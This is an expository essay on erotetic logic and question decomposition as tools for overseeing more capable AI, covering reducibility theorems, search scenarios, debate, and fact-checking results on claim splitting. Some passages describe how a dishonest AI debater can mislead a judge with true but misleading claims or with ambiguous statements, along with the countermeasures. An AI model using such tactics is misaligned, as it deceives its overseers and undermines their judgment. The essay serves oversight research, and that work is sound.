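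The general proof uses the same method. Suppose a question has n direct answers, and the premises guarantee that one of them is true without settling which. If we set one answer aside and ask of each of the others whether it is true, a single "yes" answers the main question, and "no" to all n − 1 leaves only the omitted answer. The main question erotetically implies each of these sub-questions, because "yes" picks out one answer to the main question and "no" narrows the possibilities to the rest.

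The paper calls a question proper if its presuppositions together guarantee that it has a true direct answer but don't entail any particular one. Given its presuppositions, every proper question implies a set of simple yes-no questions and reduces to them. The traveller's question is proper because it presupposes that the passport is in one of the three places. The theorem doesn't remove the risk that this presupposition is false and the passport is somewhere else.

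The list of sub-questions may be infinite. It is sure to be finite if either the main question has finitely many direct answers or entailment is compact. Compactness means that whatever follows from an infinite set of statements follows from some finite part of it. So if the premises guarantee that an infinite set of answers contains a true one, they also guarantee that some finite part of the set does, and there is no need to ask about the rest.

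Suppose someone knows that a program will eventually stop and wants to know after how many steps. Any whole number is a possible answer, so no finite list of yes-no questions is sure to settle it. What she knows entails that one of these infinitely many answers is true, but not that any particular finite group contains the true one, so this entailment isn't compact. Ordinary first-order logic is compact, so no premises in it can guarantee that one of infinitely many rival answers is true while leaving them all possible.

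Leśniewski and Wiśniewski extend this to atomic yes-no questions, which ask about a statement that contains no "and", "or", "not", "all" or "some", such as "Andrew flew by BA." A proper question whose direct answers contain no "all" or "some" reduces, on the basis of its presuppositions, to a set of atomic yes-no questions. The set can again be finite if the main question has finitely many answers or entailment is compact.

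For other proper questions, the proof also requires that whenever something has a property, the language has a name for at least one thing that has it. "Is every bolt in this bridge sound?" can then become one question for each named bolt. Entailment isn't compact in such a language, so the list of questions may be infinite. The atomic theorems also don't guarantee that the main question erotetically implies the atomic ones. For example, "Are A and B both right?" doesn't erotetically imply its atomic questions.

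These theorems would not help the transport planner much. "Which design is better, the first or the second?" has two direct answers, so the recipe gives her 2 − 1 = 1 sub-question, "Is the second design better?" This question is atomic, but it is no easier for her to answer than the original. The paper mentions a version of the result in which the sub-questions use only names and predicates that appear in the main question's answers. Those sub-questions could not mention construction costs or passenger numbers. To connect these to "better", she needs a premise such as "The second design is better if and only if it costs less and carries as many people." No theorem will supply this premise, and most of her uncertainty was about what it should be.

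### Where did Andrew go?

Premises of this connecting kind do most of the work in dynamic decomposition. Wiśniewski's main example in his slides has the question "Where did Andrew leave for: Paris, London or Rome?" and four premises:

1. Andrew left for Paris, London or Rome.
2. If he flew by Air France, he left for Paris.
3. If he did not fly by Air France, he did not leave for Rome.
4. He left for London if and only if he flew by BA or Ryanair.

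The search starts with "Did he fly by Air France?" If he did, the second premise gives Paris and the search is over. If he didn't, the third premise excludes Rome, and the first then leaves Paris or London. The next question to arise is "Did he leave for London?" Nobody has to answer it directly, because the fourth premise leads from it, through the intermediate question about airlines that the previous section described, to "Did he fly by BA?" and, if he didn't, to "Did he fly by Ryanair?" The resulting tree has four paths:

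| Air France? | BA? | Ryanair? | Andrew left for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Paris |
| No | Yes | – | London |
| No | No | Yes | London |
| No | No | No | Paris |

A search scenario is a finite tree of this kind, in which every path runs from the main question to one of its direct answers. Each sub-question must follow by erotetic implication from an earlier question on its path, alone or together with earlier statements. Some sub-questions, such as the one about London, are only intermediate steps. The others are queries, which somebody has to answer, and the tree must have a branch for every direct answer to each query. Any statement that isn't an answer to a query must be a premise or follow from earlier statements on its path.

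No premise may be a direct answer to the main question, and no sub-question may have exactly the same direct answers as the main question. All three earlier tests allowed an overseer to "split" her question into a copy of itself, and the second rule prevents this. She can still reword the question, however. For example, *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction* (Wiśniewski, 2004) includes a standard scenario that answers a question of the form "Is it the case that not B?" by asking only "Is it the case that B?"

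The golden path theorem is the main guarantee about search scenarios. If the main question is sound and all the premises are true, the scenario has at least one path on which every statement is true, every question is sound, and the last statement is a true direct answer to the main question.

We can see why by following one path down the tree from the root. The main question is sound and the premises are true, so the soundness condition on erotetic implication makes the first sub-question sound. If that sub-question is a query, one of its direct answers is true, and the tree has a branch for that answer, which we follow. Anything that follows from the true statements so far is also true, so the next sub-question is sound for the same reason as the first. The tree is finite, so the path must end, and it can end only in a direct answer to the main question.

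This argument doesn't use the narrowing condition. An overseer could therefore take the shortcut that the condition forbids, going straight from "Are A and B both right?" to "Is A right?" without the four-way question between them. She would keep the guarantee as long as every answer still has a branch and every path still ends in an answer that the statements on it entail. But she would lose the assurance that each question will be useful whatever its answer.

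The theorem guarantees that a good path exists, but the person asking stays on it only if she gets true answers. If someone wrongly tells her that Andrew flew by BA, she will conclude that he is in London. The guarantee also doesn't hold if any premise is false.

The theorem does not make a search efficient either. The premises in the example all but exclude Rome from the start. If Andrew had left for Rome, he would have flown by Air France (third premise) and therefore left for Paris (second premise). No path ends in Rome as a result, which makes the scenario "incomplete" in Wiśniewski's terms. The first three premises already narrow the question to Paris and London, and the queries about BA and Ryanair would settle it without the one about Air France. Asking about Air France first might end the search at once, but it makes the longest path three queries instead of two.

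If anyone could say whether Andrew left for London, that one answer would be enough. The longer search makes sense for someone who can get information only from the airlines. Wiśniewski recommends building scenarios from queries the asker has some means of answering, and he thinks doing this in a particular field will need both a logician and an expert in that field.

If a query is too hard, she can replace it with a complete scenario for answering it, much as a copy of the person in HCH passes a sub-question on to further copies. Wiśniewski gives rules for this replacement, which he calls embedding. He applies them repeatedly to show that in classical propositional logic, a yes-no question about any compound statement has a complete scenario whose queries are all about the atomic statements in it.

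### How many questions it takes

The number of possible answers limits how short a search can be. If the longest path in a tree of yes-no questions has k queries, the tree has at most 2ᵏ ends. If the main question has n mutually exclusive answers, any of which could be true, the tree needs at least n ends, so some path must have at least log₂ n queries. For a million possible answers, that means at least 20 queries, whereas the recipe that asks about every answer but one needs 999,999. The same minimum applies to fixed lists of questions, since k yes-no questions have only 2ᵏ combinations of answers.

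The number of queries gets near the minimum only if each query divides the remaining possibilities roughly in half. That worked in the debate about counting primes because Bob could say which half contained the error. Halving is much less practical for a planner with a million possible route maps. "Is the best map one of these 500,000?" is a yes-no question, but she would probably have to find the best map to answer it.

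An asker who has to use simple questions can also need far more queries than the minimum. "Does this program give the right output for every 64-bit input?" has only two direct answers, so the minimum is one query. But it reduces to 2⁶⁴ atomic questions, one for each input, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. The search could stop at the first wrong output, but if the program is correct, the asker has to check every input.

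In other cases the list is short, but nobody can answer the questions on it. "Will the new tram line be full in ten years?" is as simple in form as a question can be, but the planner can only wait or guess. Reducibility does not distinguish it from a question she could look up in a minute.

### When nobody knows the answer

An ordinary search scenario has no branch for "I don't know". Dorota Leszczyńska-Jasion and Paweł Łupkowski add one by giving each query three direct answers: "yes", "no" and "it is not known whether". They use Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic, in which a statement may be true, false or undecided. In this logic, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if either part is false (even if the other is undecided), and undecided otherwise.

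In one of their examples, John wants to know whether someone is a local user of a computer system, meaning someone who uses the system and lives in a certain town. He asks Ann, who has a database. The query about whether the person uses the system gets "not known" because the database has no record of it, and the query about whether he lives in the town gets "no" because the database shows that he lives elsewhere. John can still conclude that the person isn't a local user.

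The scenario for "A and B" has seven paths once "not known" is a possible answer. Four of them end in a definite answer to the main question, and only one of those four is "yes". An overseer checking a 20-step argument can therefore reject it if she knows that one step is wrong, however many other steps she is unsure about. But she can't confirm it if even one step remains undecided. When people can't judge every step, it is harder to establish that a long argument is right than that it is wrong. The reverse is true for "A or B", because one true part is enough for a "yes".

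The golden path theorem still holds in this setting, but its guarantee is weaker because the true answer at the end of the path may be that the matter is undecided. Kleene's rules also discard some information. If nobody knows whether Andrew flew by BA, then "Andrew flew by BA or he didn't" also counts as undecided, even though it cannot be false. An overseer who followed the rules mechanically would sometimes report that a question was undecided when she could easily have worked out the answer. The third answer also doesn't record why the information is missing. John would reach the same point in the tree if Ann knew the answer but would not tell him.

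### Putting questions to Nature

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka instead treated inquiry as a game between an Inquirer and a source of information called Nature. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) describes a version in which the Inquirer starts with some premises and tries to derive a conclusion from them. She can make a deduction or ask Nature a question, and any answer she gets becomes a further premise. According to Wiśniewski, the only restriction on her questions is that she must first have established their presuppositions. Before asking which airline Andrew flew by, for instance, she has to establish that he flew by one.

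This rule would have stopped the traveller from asking where her passport was until she had ruled out the taxi. But Hintikka's model has no relation like erotetic implication, because questions in it are never premises or conclusions, and which question to ask next is a matter of strategy. A search scenario, by contrast, includes a plan for every possible answer before anyone asks a question.

Hintikka and his colleagues Ilpo Halonen and Arto Mutanen proved a theorem much like the ones about reducibility. If the Inquirer may ask any yes-no question, then whatever she can establish by asking questions, she can establish by asking yes-no questions alone. They regarded the proof as almost trivial and cautioned that other questions can be dispensed with only in hindsight. Once the Inquirer has learned that Plato wrote the *Republic*, she can see that "Did Plato write it?" would have been enough.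 Before that, she may have had no reason to think of Plato, and "Who wrote it?" was the better question.

The same criticism applies to reducibility. A theorem that a suitable list of sub-questions exists doesn't give an overseer a way to find one, and finding it may require most of the knowledge she hoped to gain. This matters less if a capable AI can suggest the list, but then she depends on the AI for it.

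In the simplest form of Hintikka's game, Nature's answers are always true. Nosich, reviewing a textbook based on this approach, notes that it starts by assuming all the oracle's answers are true, and objects that the approach covers only a few of the narrowest questions a good reasoner would ask. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* allows false answers, but only when no true answer is available. This might describe a faulty instrument or an out-of-date reference book, but not a source that has the true answer and deliberately gives another. Wiśniewski's account is similar, because the answers that bring new information into a search come from a source the asker already considers reliable.

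### Questions without a list of answers

All the results about reducibility and search scenarios assume that someone can specify the direct answers to the main question and every sub-question. Wiśniewski calls this one of his less safe assumptions and accepts that it restricts what the theory covers. In *Questions and Inferences* (2001), he notes that what counts as a direct answer often depends heavily on context, and that for some questions it makes no sense to speak of a set of direct answers. The usual examples are "why" and "how" questions. An answer to "Why did the bridge collapse?" could cite a bolt, a budget cut or the law of gravity, and which of these is useful could depend on who is asking.

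He gets round this by letting a formal question stand for an ordinary question on one reading. An investigator who has narrowed the possible causes to metal fatigue, overloading and flooding can treat "Why did the bridge collapse?" as a choice among the three. In his later essay in Cordes's volume, he doubts that every ordinary question has a suitable formal counterpart, but adds that some "why" questions do. Sintonen (1993), in *In Search of Explanations*, is more hopeful and uses Hintikka's model to extend the logic of questions to requests for explanation. On this account, an inquirer explains a puzzling fact by deriving it from initial premises and Nature's answers. She therefore doesn't need a complete list of explanations before she starts, but she does need a way to recognise a good one.

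"What should we do?" raises the same difficulty, and people would most like a more capable system's help with questions of this kind. The planner can turn "What should we do about transport?" into "Which of these two designs should we build?", and the theory then applies. But if the best plan is to build neither and run more buses, her new question has no true direct answer. She can make it safe by adding "or something else", and every theorem about safe questions will then hold. Even so, a flawless search could end with "something else", and she would have to start again.

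## What is lost when a question is split?

An overseer can get a true answer to every sub-question and still draw a false conclusion. The sub-answers may not support the conclusion, or a sub-question may mean something different when someone reads it alone. A text can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Separate probabilities for several statements don't determine the probability that all of them are true. Much of the evidence on these losses comes from automated fact-checking, where systems often break a claim into smaller ones, check each against documents and combine the results.

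### Missing links

Suppose an AI tells the transport planner that the second design is better because it costs less and carries as many passengers. She checks both statements and finds that they are true. The conclusion still doesn't follow, since the second design might take 15 years longer to build. But if she may only challenge the AI's statements one at a time, she won't find a false one.

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of posts on factored cognition, deals with this by making the step from the reasons to the conclusion a statement in its own right. In Harth's formalism, an explanation for a statement s is a sequence

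(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁), where sₙ₊₁ is the statement "s₁, …, sₙ imply s"

The last statement in the sequence is the implication statement. Including it makes s follow trivially from the explanation, so anyone who disputes s must dispute at least one statement in the sequence. The planner can now say that she rejects the statement "If the second design costs less and carries as many passengers, then it is better."

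Harth uses explanations to define an idealised form of debate. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation for it. The second debater points to any statement in the explanation, including the implication statement. The first debater either explains that statement, which brings in a new implication statement, or ends the debate. The debate must end after finitely many steps, and the judge then tries to verify the last statement the second debater pointed to. The second debater wins if the judge can't verify it, even if the judge is only unsure.

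The rules could have given the second debater a special move for objecting to an inference. Harth thinks this would be a mistake, because there is no sharp line between implications and other statements. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many prime numbers follows from the axioms of set theory. Strictly speaking, a debate about it is therefore only about implications, but its steps feel like ordinary statements about numbers.

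The formalism also represents difficulty, which none of the three tests for a decomposition measures. A "cognition space" is a pair (S, d), where S contains everything a particular person would consider a statement, and d assigns each statement a positive number that measures how hard it is for her to verify. Implication statements have difficulties too, so an overseer gains nothing from an explanation with easy reasons if its implication statement is as hard to verify as the original claim.

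In debate, the judge has to verify only the final statement, so the whole path is only as difficult as that statement. In HCH, nobody knows the answer at the start, and the person has to come up with a useful explanation herself. Suppose a question has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is easy, and she can try 100 at random. She has a 1 per cent chance of finding the easy one, whereas a debater who could search all 10,000 would find it and present it. Harth conjectures that changing how people choose decompositions can therefore change how well a method works on harder problems.

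In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that the problem of missing links arose when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. In each round, the debaters made several claims, then continued the debate about only one of them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all correct but had a misleading implication, and the honest debater had to pick one of them to argue about. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate" question to each argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater could pick this question and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion.

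The meta-debate question is only about which answer the claims favour, so it requires less than an implication statement does. That suits the planner, who will rarely find a short list of facts strictly implying that one design is better. But she still has to weigh the facts against each other.

Sub-questions are jointly sufficient if every combination of their answers entails an answer to the main question. Testing for this detects a missing link between the sub-answers and the main question. For example, "it costs less" and "it carries as many passengers" don't entail that the second design is better, nor that it isn't. Adding a sub-question about whether these two facts imply that the second design is better only partly fixes this. If all the answers are "yes", the second design is better. But if it turns out to cost more, that explanation fails and the design might still be better for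 some other reason, so the main question stays open.

Missing links can also be hard to think of. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, had annotators break 1,200 political claims into yes-or-no questions, using professional fact-checkers' published reasoning. Literal questions come from the wording of a claim, while implied questions require outside knowledge. A sample of 100 claims averaged about two literal questions and one implied question each. For example, Joe Biden once cited statistics that were individually correct but came from different periods, and the fact-checkers rated the claim half true. The answer to a literal question about each figure is "yes". Whether the figures are comparable is an implied question, which serves the same purpose as an implication statement.

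The best model that Chen and colleagues trained produced 74 per cent of the annotators' literal questions but only 18 per cent of the implied ones. When it also received the fact-checkers' reasoning, the figures rose to 95 and 50 per cent. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, so these percentages don't indicate what current systems can do. The gap between literal and implied questions is more informative, because someone who splits a claim by its wording alone has no reason to ask about what the wording leaves out.

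### Lost context

A worker in factored cognition sees one piece of a problem, whose meaning may depend on the rest. Harth points out that a statement is more than a string of symbols. Nobody can judge "Now we have y = a · b" without knowing what the letters stand for, and a statement may need any amount of such context, so even a short sub-question can be complicated.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives an example from fact-checking. A chatbot wrote that the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on several factors. One splitting method turned part of this into "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A checker who sees only this sentence can't tell which aircraft it is about or what the factor is supposed to influence. Another method, designed to extract only verifiable claims, dropped the passage about success.

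The researchers looked at claims that a system had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after splitting them. Some lists of pieces left out essential details or the causal and comparative relations between parts of the text. Others contained vague references, repeated themselves, broke simple facts into too many fragments or changed the original meaning. To check that these errors mattered, the researchers had a model look for them in each list and revise it. For the method that split most finely, on a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50. Much of the damage therefore seems to have come from careless splitting and can be undone by splitting claims better.

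Rewriting each sub-question so that it makes sense alone restores only some of the missing context. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, note that such rewriting resolves references but doesn't specify the period, population or measure that a claim is about. "Unemployment is falling" has no pronoun to replace, but a checker still needs to know which months and which revision of the data it refers to. The overseer could attach this context to every sub-question, but if she attaches enough of it, each worker has the whole problem again and too little time to work on it.

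A dishonest debater can also exploit missing context. According to Barnes and Christiano, such a debater can make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning is most convenient. Their remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved to.

The three tests can easily miss lost context because they assume that every question has a fixed meaning. An overseer who applies them to her own list reads each sub-question with the whole problem in mind, so the list may pass. To find the loss, she would have to test the questions as the workers understand them. A question that has become too vague to have a true answer would then fail to preserve soundness, and one that has taken on a different meaning would probably cause the list to fail joint sufficiency.

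### True parts, misleading whole

A story can mislead by telling true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers detect this. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A reordered version makes it look as if Mike became violent because Amy went out with John.

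The benchmark has 1,303 transcripts of television episodes and passages from books, each with a correct summary. A language model split each summary into events. A program then shuffled the events to four degrees, and the model wrote a fluent new summary for each shuffled order, as if the events had happened in that order. Human annotators checked 200 of these lies. They judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96 per cent of them at every level of shuffling, and that the core events were intact in at least 98 per cent.

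Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen lie. A checker that can't tell them apart scores 50 per cent. FactScore, a well-known method that splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one, scored 50.5 per cent. The language model it used scored 64.2 per cent when it read the summaries whole. In this case, splitting removed nearly all the information that distinguished a lie from the truth.

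Whether all the parts of such a lie are true depends on how one lists them. A summary that puts the outing before the violence falsely implies that the outing came first, but FactScore doesn't include this in its list of facts. DoveScore, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, verifies the individual facts and also compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. It scored 65.3 per cent, only slightly better than reading the summary whole, and on the most lightly shuffled lies it did slightly worse (57.9 against 58.6 per cent). These comparisons used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well do better. But more recent work has also found high error rates. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 1,090 rumours from individually truthful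 posts that didn't establish them. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours, and acceptance stayed above 50 per cent after a majority vote or a review by a judge model.

A text can suggest other things besides order, such as cause, without stating them. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with ..." Most readers infer that the fight came first, and many infer that it contributed to the decision. If John had made up his mind before the fight, the sentence is misleading but still true in classical logic, where "and" does not express order or cause.

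None of the three tests detects this loss. If the overseer takes her main question to be whether both halves of the sentence are true, and asks about each half separately, her sub-questions are jointly sufficient and preserve soundness. They fail the test of step-by-step usefulness, as the earlier question about two steps of an argument did, but they would fail it in the same way if the fight really had come first, so the failure doesn't alert her to the problem. The tests compare her sub-questions with her main question, and she made her mistake earlier, when she replaced "Does this sentence give the right impression?" with "Is each part of it true?"

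A valid proof doesn't protect her either. If tariffs on France will rise by 10 per cent, it follows logically that tariffs on France or some other European countries will rise by 10 per cent. Someone who reads only the conclusion will think that other countries may be affected, though nothing in the premise supports this. Chan and colleagues suggest that language models could help here because they have learned how people read. A model would list the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim. The system would then check each inference, in effect treating it as a further sub-question, and lower the claim's score for each one that the facts don't support.

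They report no experiment, and one of their own examples counts against the proposal. People who hear that interest rates may rise reasonably infer that rates may not rise. This inference isn't logically valid, so a system that required logical support would mark down a harmless statement. A graded score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and somebody still has to decide which unsupported inferences matter.

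Kekatos and colleagues draw a related distinction between splitting that preserves a claim's truth and splitting that preserves what the claim suggests. In the 121 works they reviewed, they found no criterion even for preserving truth. Question entailment seems to be a candidate, at least for claims already translated into a formal language. It wouldn't help preserve what a claim suggests, because a suggestion that nobody writes down isn't part of the main question.

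### Lost dependence

So far the sub-answers have been "yes" or "no", but people are often unsure and give probabilities. Two separate probabilities don't determine how likely it is that both statements are true. They only set limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose two workers each report that their claim is 90 per cent likely to be true. Multiplying the two figures gives an 81 per cent chance that both are true, but this is right only if the claims are independent. If the claims are never false together, their 10 per cent chances of being false add up, which leaves an 80 per cent chance that both are true. If they are always false together, the chance that both are true is 90 per cent.

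The range widens quickly as the claims become less certain. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has about an 82 per cent chance. Without the assumption of independence, it could be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. For twenty steps at 95 per cent, the range is 0 to 95 per cent. In that case the overseer can learn almost nothing about the argument from the separate answers unless she also knows how the steps depend on one another.

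The answers to sub-questions often depend on one another. The planner's forecasts of passenger numbers and ticket revenue may both rely on the same population forecast, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Multiplying their probabilities would then make her too pessimistic. Barnes and Christiano describe a case in which multiplying makes the judge too trusting. A dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater has good reason to think that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false, so gives each a probability of 50 per cent. A judge who multiplies these gets 25 per cent for a combination that the honest debater considers impossible.

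Their remedy is to make each answer conditional on the earlier ones:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The honest debater says that A is 50 per cent likely, and that B is 0 per cent likely if A is true, so the chance that both are true is correctly zero. In factored cognition, the overseer could do the same by asking, "Suppose A is true. How likely is B?" But in an argument with 20 steps, the last question would have to include the 19 earlier steps as suppositions, and the worker answering it would need to understand most of the argument.

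Checking for joint sufficiency reveals lost dependence if the overseer's questions ask for probabilities. "How likely is A?" and "How likely is B?" are not jointly sufficient for "How likely is it that both are true?", since if each is 90 per cent likely, the probability of both could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. By contrast, "Is A true?" and "Is B true?" are jointly sufficient for "Are both true?" An overseer who assumes definite answers could therefore find nothing wrong with her list of sub-questions, but the answers would no longer be guaranteed to settle the original question once her workers gave percentages.

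Long arguments also demand more confidence than people can usually justify. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial trees of honest arguments for physics problems. Two of the trees had around 30 statements each with less than half filled in. To side with the honest debater on the final statements, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99 per cent confidence in each of 60 independent steps would give only about 55 per cent confidence in the whole argument. Stability measures how much harm small errors do, which depends on how the argument combines its steps.

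Choosing a winner is also harder when debaters give probabilities. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98 per cent likely, which is right given the evidence, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that penalises confident errors so heavily that debaters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

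### What splitting can reveal

Checking a claim as a whole can also hide errors, because a checker who finds good evidence for one half may approve all of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its own system tended to wrongly accept complex statements on partial evidence when it left them whole. Asking a separate question about each half makes the missing evidence much harder to overlook.

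Sub-questions also help with finding evidence. Chen and colleagues had several models pick out the relevant paragraphs from fact-checkers' articles. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of selected paragraphs that are relevant with the share of relevant paragraphs that are selected. The best model score was 40.9 out of 100 using the original claim, 44.7 using sub-questions from a model, and 59.6 using the annotators' sub-questions, so most of the gain depended on asking good questions. People scored 69.0. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that splitting helped most where the evidence for different parts of a claim conflicted, and attributed this to better retrieval of evidence for partly correct claims.

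Other results are less favourable. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because sub-questions about side issues drew the model's reasoning away from the central point.

Hu, Long and Wang offer an explanation for the disagreement. Let A(whole) and A(part) be a checker's accuracy on the original claim and on its simpler pieces. Let e be the chance that irrelevant or misleading evidence spoils the check of the whole claim, and let E be the combined chance of error from the splitting itself and from searching for evidence several times. Splitting then pays only if

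A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5 per cent. If a weak checker judges 70 per cent of whole claims and 90 per cent of pieces correctly, splitting helps as long as E is below 26 per cent. If a strong checker judges 92 per cent of whole claims and 95 per cent of pieces correctly, splitting helps only if E is below 8 per cent.

Their experiments fit this pattern, although they didn't measure e and E directly. On single claims from Wikipedia, splitting lowered the balanced accuracy of a fairly strong checker from 80.0 per cent to between 71.1 and 76.8, depending on the splitting method. Two of the three methods slightly improved a weak checker, from 54.8 per cent to 56.3 and 56.9. The effect of splitting also depended on the length of the text. When they had GPT-4o split texts into an exact number of pieces, F1 on texts with a single claim fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting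 to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise treats the right size of piece as dependent on the checker.

The rule that combines the answers can lose information that the splitting revealed. If a system accepts a claim only when it finds support for every piece, it can reject a true claim over one unimportant detail that is hard to verify. *DecMetrics* (2025) suggests that this caused a slight fall in performance in its own tests. Chen and colleagues instead rated claims on a six-point scale of truthfulness, using the share of sub-questions answered "yes". The ratings were off by about one point on average, and by 0.73 points after a person removed the irrelevant questions. This rule gives every question equal weight, so a claim with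 two trivial truths and two serious falsehoods is rated half true.

When a claim is split into smaller ones, the evidence supplied with each may matter as much as the split itself. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each claim as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label. A language model judging the whole rumours had an F1 of 0.56. Its F1 was 0.63 when it was given the smaller claims, each with its correct label and its own evidence. When it was given the correct labels but the same full set of evidence after every claim, its F1 was 0.59, too small an improvement to be statistically reliable. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, repeating the evidence without any labels reduced F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

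Much of the gain came from the labels. When Akhter and colleagues removed them and left each small claim with only its own evidence, F1 on the rumours fell to 0.55, slightly below the score for judging each rumour whole. F1 was 0.60 when the model predicted the labels itself, though many of its predictions were wrong. The model did best when people had already answered the sub-questions correctly and matched the evidence to each answer.

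## What do sub-questions take for granted?

A question can commit whoever answers it to a claim that nobody has checked. Every direct answer implies the question's presuppositions, so an overseer who accepts any direct answer accepts them too. She can accept an unchecked claim this way even if her main question is safe, because a sub-question may be risky.

### A fault in neither library

A team releases a new version of its online shop, and customers' payments start to fail. The release changes the team's own pricing code and updates two libraries (packages of code that other people maintain), one for dates and one for the database. The overseer's main question is "Is the fault in our own code?" This question is safe, because payments are certainly failing and the cause either is in the team's code or isn't. An AI system helping her suggests the sub-question "Which of the two library updates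 caused the fault?" In fact, the new pricing code rounds some totals wrongly, and the bank rejects those payments.

Neither direct answer to the sub-question is true. A worker who sees only this question and a description of each update might notice that the database update is much larger and choose it. If the database update caused the fault, the team's own code presumably didn't, so the overseer concludes that the answer to her main question is "no". She would have concluded the same if the worker had chosen the date library, because the sub-question was worded so that either answer would lead her to "no".

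The mistake can then affect questions higher in the tree. If the overseer asked about the team's code because she wanted to know whether the company's other shops could use it, she will now approve it, and the rounding error will reach those shops too. The mistake can also affect later sub-questions. If the next one is "Which change in the database update caused the fault?", another worker will probably find a change that looks suspicious, and the explanation will become more detailed but no more accurate. This team will at least learn that something is wrong when it restores the old database library and payments still fail. An overseer asking about economic policy may have to wait years for a warning like that.

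Asking for probabilities doesn't help if the worker has to divide 100 per cent between the two libraries. An answer of 80 per cent for the database library and 20 per cent for the date library leaves no chance that the pricing code is to blame, even though it sounds cautious.

### Asking only questions that arise

Requiring erotetic implication would have ruled out the team's sub-question. The soundness condition requires each direct answer to the main question to guarantee that the sub-question has a true answer. "No, the fault isn't in our code" doesn't guarantee this, because a server might have failed, and "Yes, it is" practically rules out a true answer. The inference becomes valid under the basic definition if the overseer adds the premise that one of the two updates was the sole cause. But that premise already answers her main question, so the inference is still invalid under the strong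 version of the relation, which requires each sub-answer to add something to the premises.

Hintikka's rule gives more practical guidance. It requires an inquirer to establish a question's presupposition before asking the question. To follow it, the team could restore both old libraries and keep the rest of the release. If payments still failed, the updates would not be the explanation, and the team would have no reason to ask which one was responsible. The overseer would learn far more about her main question from this test than from the loaded sub-question.

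In *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb defend a similar rule for wondering. They argue that it is rational to wonder about a question only if one's background information evokes it, which means that the information guarantees the question has a true direct answer but does not already supply one. In one example, Xander knows that Willow will read exactly one of *Frankenstein*, *Ulysses* and *Beloved*, but he wonders only whether it will be *Frankenstein* or *Ulysses*. They call this question "neglectful" and recommend that he add *Beloved* to it.

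Whether an overseer satisfies the norm depends on what counts as background information. Willard-Kyle and colleagues prefer to count only what a person knows, but they offer many alternatives, including what she believes and what her evidence is. An overseer who wrongly believes that a library is at fault satisfies the norm if beliefs count. If only knowledge counts, she breaks it, since nobody can know something false, but she can't tell that she is breaking it. The norm therefore does little to protect her against an assumption she is confident about. It is more useful against assumptions she hasn't noticed, because asking herself "How do I know that it was one of these two?" would probably make her notice them.

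The second half of the norm suits overseers less well. On the preferred version, it is irrational to wonder whether a logical truth is true, because whatever one knows already entails it. But someone checking an AI's proof has to wonder about this. Willard-Kyle and colleagues accept the consequence, but reply that the norm describes an ideal, that people who fall short of it often have a good excuse, and that anyone who dislikes the result can replace entailment with something weaker. The first half, which excludes loaded questions, doesn't have this consequence.

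The norm also applies to several questions at once. In one of the paper's examples, someone wonders both who finished the ice cream and why you finished it. The second question presupposes an answer to the first, so nobody's information can evoke both. A single person would probably notice this, but it is easy to miss in factored cognition, where one worker might be asked "Did the database update cause the fault?" and another "Why did the database update cause the fault?" If the second worker finds a plausible mechanism, the overseer may count it as independent support for a "yes" to the first question, even though the second worker had to assume that "yes" to answer at all.

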